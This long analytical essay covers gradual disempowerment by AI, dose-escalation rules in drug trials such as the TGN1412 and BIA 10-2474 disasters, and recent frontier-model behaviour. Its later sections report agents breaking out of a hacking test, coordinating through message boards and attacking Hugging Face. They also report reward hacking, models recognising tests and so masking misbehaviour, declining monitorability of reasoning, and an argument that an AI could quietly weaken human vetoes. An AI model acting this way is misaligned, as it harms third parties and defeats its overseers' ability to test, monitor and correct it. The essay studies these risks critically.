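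### Steps that get harder to undo

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano discussed how people might lose the ability to go back. He imagined a society that had delegated its work to the equivalent of a hundred billion AI employees. By then, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the system they had created could stop them from taking the work back.

People can lose the practical ability to reverse the transition long before any AI could resist them. For example, a tax office with 1,000 inspectors might automate a tenth of the work every two years, with 100 inspectors leaving at each step. They could come back at first, but every two years half of those still available retire, move away or forget the rules. The office trains nobody new because it expects to need fewer inspectors.

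| Steps taken so far | Needed to undo the latest step | Needed to undo all steps | Former inspectors still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 194 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |

A careful reviewer who asked before each step whether the office could reverse it would always find that it could, since the 100 people who had just left would be enough. But from the second step on, the office can no longer reverse all the steps taken so far, and after the tenth it would be 800 inspectors short.

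Going more slowly makes this worse. If the office took a step every four years instead of every two, it would lose three-quarters of the available former inspectors between steps, and only about 133 would remain after ten steps. Keeping a slow transition reversible requires continuing to train people for work they may never do, and a finance minister will want to cut the training budget.

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that people may stop investing in human skills before AI can replace them. A student who expects software to do the accounts in ten years has little reason to become an accountant now, and the resulting shortage of accountants makes the software necessary. Network effects add to this dependence. Once most suppliers and customers use AI systems that deal with each other, a firm that wants to bring a person back into the process has trouble doing business with them.

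Attitudes may change too. At the RAND workshops, some participants were sure that nobody would let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could imagine becoming comfortable with it. Geist and Lohn had the impression that the difference was generational. A forty-year transition will end under leaders who grew up with its early steps and may see no reason to reverse them.

### Whether people would notice in time

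The most natural objection is that people would see their influence shrinking and stop it. They have often stopped other slow harms. Cities cleaned up their air and governments restricted child labour, although powerful businesses profited from inaction in both cases.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that noticing problems is not enough when people are also losing the means to correct them. Nineteenth-century factory workers could put pressure on owners by striking because the owners still needed their labor. Workers whose labor nobody needs would not have that leverage.

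It may also be hard to notice that a gradual transition is going wrong. *What failure looks like* describes a scenario in which there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In this scenario, people do get richer for a while, what the AIs do looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying, and a state that slows down soon falls behind economically and militarily. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about armed forces, where subtle losses of control may go undetected until people have ceded their authority.

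Employees of AI companies reacted quickly to the attack on Hugging Face by calling for tools to pace development. But the attack happened at a definite time and had a clear victim, so their reaction is weak evidence of how people would respond to losing a few percent of their influence each year.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different criticism, that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people are being disempowered. This assumption needs defending because chip factories depend on reliable electricity, peace and customers with money, and all three disappear in Kasirzadeh's scenario. If disruption halted AI progress early, people might get a chance to recover. The criticism is weaker against *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which the economy may keep growing while people lose their place in it.

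### Whether aligned AI would protect its users

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* warns that people could lose power, and even die out, without anyone building a power-seeking AI. If every AI faithfully served its user, one might instead expect the AIs to defend people's influence, for example by warning users that a proposed law would weaken voters, or by helping workers to organise.

Gradual AI transitions carry their own risks partly because each AI can do exactly what its user asks while society moves in a direction nobody chose. Suppose a million people each run a small business. Replacing the staff with AI saves an owner $10,000 but does $20,000 of damage to everyone's shared influence, which comes to two cents per owner. A loyal assistant therefore advises its owner to go ahead. When all million owners follow this advice, each saves $10,000 but loses $20,000 worth of influence.

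An AI's loyalty to one person can also harm another directly. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an AI that helps one person while a bystander shares the same space. When the AI could intervene directly, the bystander lost power in 96 percent of the generated settings if the AI tried to infer its user's goal and help with it, and in 27 percent if it tried to keep its user's options open. The assistant's design clearly matters, but the simulated environments were simple, so the percentages can't be applied to an economy.

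*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even without competition, a single AI whose only goal is human welfare could rationally leave people with formal authority but no real power. A human veto gets in the way of the AI's plans, and a measure of welfare may count weakening that veto as only a small loss. On this account, an AI could be trusted to protect people's ability to overrule it only if it valued that ability for its own sake or gave it great weight.

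The objection still has some merit. The million owners lose because each decides alone, and loyal assistants could make it much easier for them to negotiate a joint limit and check that everyone keeps it. That would require assistants built to look for such agreements and owners who ask for them.

### Whether a sudden transition would be any better

These arguments count against staging only if a leap would avoid the losses, and for the first two mechanisms it probably would not. Replacing workers with machines in one year weakens their bargaining power at least as much as replacing them over thirty. Christiano thinks the problems are worse when progress is fast. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects basically the same problems to occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world, leaving even fewer people able to respond.

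A gradual transition can itself cause harm if people come to depend on a technology before its early faults have appeared. If a tax agency replaces all 1,000 of its inspectors at once, they still know their jobs the next day and can return if the new system fails immediately. This advantage lasts only a few years, and it disappears if the system can prevent its own removal. A sudden transition is therefore better in this respect mainly for technologies whose faults appear early and which people can still switch off. A superintelligence launched all at once may not meet either condition.

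### Measuring the total

A gradual transition at least leaves time to measure its cumulative effects. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of their three systems, such as AI's share of the economy, as distinct from the shares that go to labour and capital. Someone has to compare each reading with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous year's. Measurement also has to continue when nobody is proposing a new step, because people can come to rely more on a system that hasn't changed.

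Kasirzadeh wants different bodies to monitor different sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks that build up across many banks. A central authority would oversee the most advanced AI. In the hospital example, the sectoral bodies would have to model the nine systems together, because adding up the individual reports would still make the risk look low.

Nobody knows where the limits lie. The review board in the first example knew that officials had to keep half of the decisions, but a real board would have to guess. Kasirzadeh says that finding early signs of an approaching threshold is still an open problem. Even if a board knew the limit, measurement error would force it to stop earlier. A board that can measure the officials' share only to within five percentage points has to stop at 55 percent, after eleven steps instead of thirteen.

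The indicators may mislead. If Christiano is right that AI will be better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, an automated agency judged by how much control people report having will get better at making them feel in control, whether or not they are. Practical exercises are harder to fake. The tax office could switch off its software for a week each year and see how much of the work its staff and former staff can do. The hospital could rehearse a blackout with all nine systems running.

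The measured total also has to affect whether the next step is approved. Someone needs the authority to refuse the ninth system because the first eight have used up the safety margin. Its maker will object, with some justification, that its product is no worse than the first.

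## What dose escalation in clinical trials shows

Doctors who test a toxic new drug also set rules, before they start, for when to refuse the next step. They begin with a low dose and raise it in steps, only if the people who took the last dose tolerated it well enough. Researchers have run many of these trials, so their record is a good place to check whether the results of a small step help predict the results of the next one.

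A new drug normally goes through three phases before a regulator decides whether a company may sell it. In Phase I, doctors test which doses are safe in a few dozen people. In Phase II, they test whether one or two of those doses work in a larger group of patients, and in Phase III they compare the drug with existing treatments in hundreds or thousands of people. Doctors keep watching for side effects after approval, because the earlier phases would probably miss one that affects one patient in ten thousand. They therefore raise the dose while few people are taking the drug, and give it to more people once the dose has settled. An AI company that releases a stronger model to the public every few months, by contrast, raises the technology's capability and the number of people exposed to it at the same time.

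### Three patients at a time

Phase I cancer trials usually aim to find the maximum tolerated dose. According to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, this is in practice the dose at which about 20 to 33 percent of patients have a dose-limiting toxicity, meaning an unacceptable side effect. Doctors accept this much harm because the patients are very ill and a higher dose will probably work better against the tumour.

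The most common rule is the 3+3 design. Doctors give a dose to three patients. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three patients get the next higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors increase it only if none of these three has one. If two or more patients at the same dose have dose-limiting toxicities, escalation stops and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose.

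If a dose causes a toxicity with probability *p*, the chance that the doctors go up from it is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients is harmed. The second is the chance that exactly one is harmed, 3p(1 − p)², times the chance that none of the next three is harmed, (1 − p)³.

| True toxicity rate at the dose | Chance of going up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
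| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

Doctors would therefore raise the dose about one time in six even when the current dose seriously harms half of all patients. Three patients are too few to show much. If none of them has a toxicity, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is 63 percent, because at that rate three patients in a row would have no toxicity about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The same calculation gave a bound of one in a thousand for a system that had completed 3,000 uses without a failure.

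Patients are safer than these figures suggest, because a trial has to get past the lower doses first. Suppose five doses cause toxicities in 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent of patients. Only 31 percent of trials would reach the fifth dose, and 5 percent would go beyond it. This protection depends on the lower doses also causing some harm. If the first four doses were harmless and the fifth harmed half the patients, every trial would reach the fifth.

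### Learning about doses nobody has taken

Under the 3+3 rule, doctors look only at results from the current dose. In 1990 John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method, in which each result changes the estimated toxicity of every dose. Doctors begin with a guess at how toxicity rises with the dose and revise it by Bayes' rule as results come in. The next patients get the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target.

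Suppose a drug has four possible doses and the target is 25 percent. To keep the arithmetic short, the doctors consider only three curves: the expected curve, a "mild" curve that is its square, and a "harsh" curve that is its square root.

| Curve | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.2% | 0.8% | 6% | 24% |
| Expected | 4% | 9% | 25% | 49% |
| Harsh | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |

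After dose 1, the doctors give the mild and expected curves a probability of 40 percent each and the harsh one 20 percent. Three patients then take dose 2, and none has a toxicity. The chance of that result is 98 percent under the mild curve, 75 percent under the expected one and 34 percent under the harsh one. Multiplying each chance by its curve's starting probability, then dividing by the sum of the three products, gives new probabilities of 51, 40 and 9 percent. The estimated chance of toxicity at dose 3, which nobody has taken yet, is the average of the three curves weighted by these probabilities, or 18 percent. At dose 4 it is 38 percent. Dose 3 is closer to the target, so the next patients get it.

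The method can be less cautious than the 3+3 rule after a bad result, as the last row below shows.

| Toxicities in three patients at dose 2 | Probability of the harsh curve | Estimated toxicity at dose 2 | Next dose, 3+3 | Next dose, continual reassessment | Next dose, overdose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 7% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 47% | 18% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 81% | 26% | 1 | 2 | 1 |

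With two toxicities in three patients, the estimate for dose 2 is almost exactly on target, so the method would give that dose again. It treats an estimate slightly above the target as no worse than one slightly below it. In 1998 James Babb, André Rogatko and Shelemyahu Zacks proposed escalation with overdose control, which limits the probability that a dose exceeds the target, often to 25 percent. In the example, dose 2 exceeds the target only under the harsh curve. After a single toxicity the probability of that curve is already 47 percent, so the next patients get dose 1. Overdose control is closer to what a planner would want if going too high were much worse than going too low.

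These designs need a complete result from each patient, which is a problem if a side effect can take months to appear. Ying Kuen Cheung and Rick Chappell's time-to-event version, from 2000, gives partial credit for incomplete observations. A patient who has completed a share *w* of the observation period without a toxicity contributes 1 − wp to the calculation, compared with 1 − p for the full period. If the three patients at dose 2 have been well for two months out of six, the probability of the harsh curve falls from 20 to 16 percent, and it would fall to 9 percent if they were well for all six. The simple weighting assumes that a toxicity is equally likely at any time in the period. If toxicities nearly always came in the last month, two months without one would be almost no evidence of safety, yet the method would give them a third of the full credit.

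The newer designs often do better in simulations. *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials* reports simulations of a drug whose true maximum tolerated dose was 150 milligrams per square metre of body surface. On average, the 3+3 rule estimated that dose at 125 and used 19.4 patients, of whom 2.9 had toxicities. Continual reassessment, a newer design, estimated it at 141 with 15.5 patients and 2.5 toxicities.

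Continual reassessment can lose its advantage when a trial tests fewer doses. Hinsley, in *Selected Abstracts from the 2019 NCRI Cancer Conference*, simulated trials with only three doses. The 3+3 rule found the right dose 46 percent of the time on average, and continual reassessment between 36 and 49 percent, depending on the starting guess and the number of patients treated together. With one poor guess, continual reassessment was right less than 10 percent of the time in the least favourable case. Results at one dose help doctors predict the effects of the next only to the extent that their assumed dose-toxicity curve has roughly the right shape.

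Many doctors have kept the older 3+3 rule. Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012), in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, found that 49 percent of 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs used 3+3 and only 7 percent used a form of continual reassessment. Most of the rest used accelerated titration, which raises the dose faster at the start. Jaki, Clive and Weir (2013), in *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer*, suggest that rules like 3+3 may survive only because they are easy to explain.

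### Six men in one hour

All of these designs start from a first dose that has already been chosen, and that choice can be wrong, as it was in a trial on 13 March 2006 in a research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London.

The drug was TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. The company TeGenero had tested it on monkeys and chose a first human dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. According to slides published by PMDA, Japan's medicines agency, this was one five-hundredth of the dose that had not harmed monkeys. But the monkey tests did not reliably predict the drug's effects in people. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, suggests that a subtle difference between the human and monkey versions of the drug's target made it far more potent in people.

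The fullest statistical account is the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). The plan was to treat 32 healthy volunteers in groups of eight, with six in each group on the drug and two on a placebo. Staff gave the first infusion at 8 a.m. and the sixth at 9 a.m. Symptoms began one to two hours after an infusion, so all six men had received the drug by the time the first could have shown any sign of harm. By midnight all six needed intensive care. Day (2006) reported in *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* that they had multiple organ failure. All survived, some with lasting effects.

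If staff had waited two hours after dosing the first man, probably only one volunteer would have fallen ill instead of six. According to the volunteers' information sheet, staff would stagger the infusions, but "for practical reasons" rather than for safety. TeGenero had foreseen that the drug might cause a dangerous release of immune signals, but judged the risk low. The medical assessor at the British medicines regulator did not question the gap between volunteers, and the ethics committee did not question the plan to treat eight people within two hours.

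The government's inquiry, led by the molecular biologist Gordon Duff, provisionally concluded that the animal studies had met the formal requirements but had not predicted a safe human dose, according to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*. The inquiry recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to one person and waiting for any reaction before treating anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*.

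In 2007 the European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on these trials. For high-risk drugs, companies could no longer rely only on the highest dose that had left animals unharmed, but also had to estimate the smallest dose likely to have any biological effect in people. This requirement did not apply to the drug in the next disaster, because it did not count as high-risk.

### No warning at the lower doses

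BIA 10-2474 was a possible painkiller from the Portuguese company Bial. It blocks the enzyme FAAH, which breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. The research company Biotrial tested it on healthy volunteers in Rennes, France, from July 2015. Two weeks after the trial went wrong, the French medicines agency (ANSM) set up a committee of scientists, whose findings are in the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016).

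The trial started carefully, with a first dose of 0.25 milligrams, about one four-hundredth of what the animal studies suggested was safe. Volunteers first took single doses, in eight steps up to 100 milligrams, and in each group one person on the drug and one on a placebo went before the others. Further groups then took the drug every day for ten days, at 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and finally 50 milligrams, with everyone in a group starting at the same time.

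| Volunteers | Amount taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single-dose group | 100 mg once | No serious harm |
| Fourth repeated-dose group | 20 mg a day for 10 days, 200 mg in all | No serious harm |
| Fifth repeated-dose group | 50 mg a day for 5 or 6 days, 250–300 mg in all | One death, four others ill |

The fifth group started on 6 January 2016. On the evening of the fifth day, one volunteer went to hospital in a serious condition. At eight the next morning, before the results of his brain scan were known, staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The hospitalised volunteer was brain-dead three days after his symptoms began. Four of the others also developed neurological symptoms, and two of them still had problems with memory or coordination when they left hospital.

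None of the earlier volunteers had reacted this way. Two people in the 10-milligram group had brief spells of blurred vision, which the investigators discounted because nobody at higher doses had the same trouble. ANSM's committee wrote that the harm occurred "as if something gave way or swung suddenly at a specific dose". Eighty-four other volunteers took the drug without serious harm, but only six of them had taken 20 milligrams a day for ten days. Six people without a toxicity give an upper bound of 39 percent on the risk of toxicity at that dose, and estimating the risk at 50 milligrams from their results requires assuming a dose-response curve.

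Similar drugs had also been reassuring, since none of the about ten other FAAH inhibitors already developed had caused this kind of damage. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that American and European regulators later concluded that the harm was specific to BIA 10-2474 and did not come from blocking the enzyme.

The lower doses had still produced useful information, from blood tests rather than side effects. The tests showed that 5 milligrams already blocked almost all of the enzyme. The animal studies had suggested this would take about ten times as much. A dose of 50 milligrams could therefore do little more good, but it left far more of the drug free to act on other parts of the brain. Nobody revised the plan, which would have gone on to 100 milligrams.

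From about 20 milligrams a day, exposure to the drug also began to rise faster than the dose. Biotrial left 19 days between the last two groups, but the newest blood data available when it approved the 50-milligram dose came from the 10-milligram group. It could have caught the problem only by waiting for the results from the 20-milligram group. The dose had doubled at each earlier step, but the last step, from 20 to 50 milligrams, multiplied it by two and a half. The committee thought it was common sense to take smaller steps near the top of the dose range.

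The protocol would have stopped the trial for severe reactions only if four volunteers in a group of eight had them. Two of the eight were on a placebo, so that meant four of the six taking the drug.

### What the rules now require

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), in force since February 2018, revised the 2007 version. It covers most of what went wrong in the two trials:

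- The first dose for healthy volunteers should normally be too low to have the drug's intended effect.
- In every group, including those taking repeated doses, one person on the drug should normally start before the others.
- Steps should be smaller where effects rise steeply or where exposure rises faster than the dose.
- Healthy volunteers should generally not go above the range in which the drug has its intended effect, and planners should take account of the point at which its target is fully blocked.
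- The next group has to wait until the team has reviewed the results from the one before. The protocol may let the team extend this review, but shortening it always requires a formal amendment.

Treating one volunteer first would have made a large difference in London, where the reaction took an hour or two, but in Rennes it took five days. If one Rennes volunteer had started a day before the rest, the others would still have taken four doses of 50 milligrams by the evening he fell ill, and nobody knows whether that would have been enough to harm them. The ceiling on the dose would have protected them better. It depends on knowing how the drug works, but doctors can apply it before anyone is hurt.

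The two trials therefore give some support to both sides of the dispute about whether small steps inform later ones. In Rennes, a good safety record at 20 milligrams was a poor guide to the effects of 50, but measurements made during the escalation gave good reasons to stop well before 50. In London, there were no earlier human doses to learn from, so the judgment of safety depended entirely on inference from monkeys. Only treating fewer people at once could have limited the harm.

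### Where AI differs from a drug

A doctor can always halve a dose, because doses are measured on a single scale. Exposure to an AI system has similar scales, such as the number of users, but capability does not. Two models trained with the same computing power can have different abilities, and a new model may be much better at finding security flaws but hardly better at anything else. Merlin Stein, who worked on a report about drug-style oversight of AI for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a related point in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?*. He said that "frontier AI" is hard to define because the frontier keeps moving.

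Dose-escalation designs also assume that harm never falls as the dose rises, so if 20 milligrams proves too toxic, a drug company cannot propose 50 or any other higher dose. Some AI failures, however, become rarer in stronger models. For instance, GPT-6 Astra passed a test in which its weaker predecessor often attacked nearby security systems. A developer can therefore respond to a bad result by promising that the next model will be better, and may be right about that failure while other dangers grow.

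In a trial, a drug's harm to one volunteer doesn't spread to the others. The men on a placebo in London were in no danger from the six on the drug, and either trial could have harmed only a small group of people. An AI system can harm people who never agreed to take part, as when OpenAI's agents left a test and attacked Hugging Face. This difference matters for the statistics as well as the ethics, because doctors find the maximum tolerated dose by harming some patients. They can aim for a toxicity rate of 25 percent because the other patients survive and the trial goes on. Doctors couldn't find the limit with any dose-escalation design if a single toxic reaction could kill everyone.

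The drug also stays the same throughout a trial. The 50 mg dose of BIA 10-2474 contained the same molecule as the 20 mg dose, and even then the lower dose was a poor guide to the higher one. A new AI model is a different system from the last one, more like a new drug from a familiar family, and BIA 10-2474 came from a family that had looked safe. Even a single AI product may not stay fixed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that providers release new versions of their language models, while the organisations using them rewrite prompts and change the documents the model draws on. Some people also fear that an AI, unlike a drug, might behave well on purpose until it reached a stage where it could succeed at something else.

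Drug trials need permission from a regulator and an ethics committee, while the developers of general AI models have mostly decided for themselves when to take the next step. Outside approval does not guarantee safety, however. Both trials had it, and the French committee found that the Rennes trial complied with the rules. It also found that the main safety document was full of mistakes, and that fewer than two of its 63 pages of laboratory and animal data concerned whether the drug would work for its planned use.

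AI developers have two advantages over doctors. They can run a model on thousands of tasks for less than the cost of treating one patient, so they rarely have to rely on a sample of three. They can also run a system without letting it affect anything, which is impossible with a drug because a patient either takes it or doesn't. These advantages help most in finding ordinary failures under conditions that resemble the tests.

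### Proposals to test AI like a drug

Proposals for AI in hospitals use the second of these advantages. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) sets out four phases for introducing a medical AI system. Developers first test its components. The system then runs silently alongside doctors, while staff record what it would have done and how often it would have disagreed with the doctors. In the third phase, doctors use it in a trial but keep the final say. In the fourth, the hospital monitors it in normal use and can suspend or retire it. Success in the silent phase does not by itself justify starting the trial. Each move to a new phase requires criteria set in advance, named people responsible for it, a way to go back and a written list of the remaining risks.

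*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* proposes a similar approach for AI features in medical and research software, with limited releases and stopping criteria fixed beforehand. It also cites Rosenthal and colleagues, who would let a model change during a trial as long as the trial's rules cover the changes and monitoring continues. This accounts for the fact that a model, unlike a drug, may change during a trial, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret because early and late patients have in effect used different systems.

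These plans suit a tool with a defined job, such as summarising a patient's notes, where doctors can tell a good answer from a bad one. For general models, the usual proposal is approval regulation, often called "an FDA for AI" after the American drug regulator. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as a system in which the government requires a minimum of testing and bases licensing at least partly on the results. They think a simple copy of drug regulation would fit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define, some harms are too uncertain to assign probabilities to, and risks can spread from one user to others. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable, but recommends several preparatory steps before regulators apply such a system to frontier models.

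The best argument for approval regulation may be the research it forces companies to do. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI systems are also poorly understood, and a company that needs evidence to sell its product will produce some. A fine is a weaker incentive, because a rich company can treat it as a business expense. The Rennes trial suggests that regulators should also ask for the right evidence, since the most important findings in that trial concerned how the drug worked.

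*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a general model could do more damage than delaying a medicine, because it would slow progress across the whole economy. It also argues that large companies can survive a long approval process while start-ups and universities cannot. The point about start-ups and universities is hard to dispute, but whether delay does more damage depends on what it prevents. Delay is hard to justify if the worst outcome is a faulty product that the company can recall, and much easier to justify if the harm would be permanent.

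The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains in a 2026 commentary that American officials have already created something like an FDA for AI without saying what the standard is. After the government held back Anthropic's Claude Fable for weeks and reportedly asked OpenAI to delay another model, the institute wrote that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". The Royal Statistical Society made a similar criticism of drug trials in 2007, when it asked researchers to define "safety" in measurable terms. In a cancer trial, everyone involved knows before the first dose what counts as a toxicity and how many toxicities will end the escalation. Regulators could set comparable limits for AI failures that are common enough to count. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they would have to choose earlier signs to count and justify linking them to the catastrophe.

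## What AI systems have revealed about their successors

Early signs matter only if they help people predict what comes later. The AI models of 2025 and 2026 allow a first check of this, because their developers have described in detail how several of them failed, and newer models have already followed.

### How large the steps were

Whether recent steps in capability were small depends on the measure. In ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's test, an AI must work out the rules and goal of simple turn-based games without instructions. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do.

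All three scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's tools for managing the model's memory. The gap was widest at low reasoning effort, where Astra scored 17.5 percent with the standard harness and 98 percent with the other. An ability can therefore jump without a new model, if someone finds a better way to use the old one. A developer who had tested Astra only at low effort with the standard harness would have badly underestimated it.

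ARC Prize had also wrongly predicted that AI would need many more moves than people even in games it could solve. With OpenAI's memory tools, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize now thinks leading models either learn how a game works or don't, and that those that do play about as efficiently as people. This may be one reason the scores rose so fast.

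Broader measures have risen much more steadily. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines each model's results on at least four tests from a pool of more than three dozen. Epoch AI reports that the record has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Eleven models set new records between the start of 2025 and June 2026, and none beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points, about half the width of the 90 percent confidence interval for the newest of them. A line with the same slope, starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, reaches 165 in early September 2026, two points below the 167 that Epoch AI gave Astra.

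On another combined index, Astra scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

These results are compatible. Suppose an index is the average of 40 skills, and each skill jumps from 0 to 100 all at once. If one skill jumps every month, the index rises by 2.5 points a month, so its next value is easy to predict. But a planner worried about one dangerous ability, such as finding security flaws, needs to know which skill will jump next, and the index can't be used to predict that.

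The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was an ordinary step that crossed an important threshold. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work. But it is also the first public OpenAI model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Small steps make such a crossing easier to handle only if people have decided beforehand where the threshold is and what to do when a model reaches it.

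### From cheating on tests to an attack

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task in the way its designers intended. In 2016, OpenAI described a simple case in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. Ten years later, language models were doing something similar on long and difficult tasks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises a study by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. In that study, at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. About 25 of the 44 incidents of misbehaviour METR analysed involved deception.

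The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as cheating of this kind. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back data as proof, without access to the internet or to other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files anyway. About 700 of them joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

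Most parts of the attack had happened before on a smaller scale, as the technical report by OpenAI describes.

| Date in 2026 | Setting | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Training | One agent, whose task was impossible without the internet, tried to break out through a shared service and failed |
| 12–13 May | Training | Agents left requests for missing files where other agents could find them, and a message board developed |
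| 26 May | Research runs | Agents reached the internet and used other people's exposed login details on Hugging Face |
| 26 June | Hacking test | Agents took control of the shared service |
| 4 July | Hacking test | The agents' activity made the service crash |
| 8–13 July | Hacking test | After staff had blocked the earlier routes, agents built a new message board, found another way out and broke into Hugging Face |

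Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Anyone who had seen the whole list on 7 July could have predicted another escape. A collective attack by hundreds of agents would have been harder to predict from tests of single agents. METR found that the agents did things together that none could have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

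The task an agent was given was a strong clue to whether it would cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join in. A developer who wants an early warning can therefore look at what a model does when it has plenty of time to reason and no honest way to succeed.

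Training appears to have made the problem worse. When OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the main model behind the attack. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it gained access to the original and copied it. Training rewarded the agent, which made similar behaviour more likely. The same model had been in training while the first message board was running.

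The training process therefore carried the fault into the next system before anyone repaired it. If each step in the earlier four-step example raised the later risks by a third instead of lowering them by a third, the total risk would be 31 percent rather than 12.5 percent.

OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions to the tasks, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the right answers, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had got them. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

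METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not study the events that occurred during training. The evidence that the July attack grew out of earlier failures therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. The company had reasons to play down its mistakes, but it published a list of them.

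### Whether developers can still see what models do

A good test result is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes how Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI, worked with OpenAI to train the company's o3 model to follow written rules against covert actions, such as hiding information relevant to a task. Across 26 evaluations, the model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But its reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

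Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain the whole fall. For awareness alone to produce a fall that large, the trained model would have to recognise about 97 percent of the tests it would otherwise have failed. Later models may come closer to that. Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in about 41 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples, according to Forkast.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 41 percent of tests, it misbehaves in 5.9 percent of all tests. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95 percent, it misbehaves in 0.5 percent. The developer may believe that the successor is much safer, even though both models misbehave 10 percent of the time in real use.

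Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, and in March 2026 this looked fairly dependable. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked 13 models to control how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters, and that they mostly failed across more than 13,000 tasks. Models that can't control their reasoning in these ways would also find it hard to keep a plan out of it.

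This reassurance lasted six months. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1 percent on a measure of such control and Astra scored 60.9 percent. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, but developers have to expect such signs to become harder to find as models improve.

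Part of the change may come from Astra's design. Astra is a looped transformer, which repeats some of its internal calculations before it writes anything, so more of the work can happen where nobody can read it. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further, until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all.

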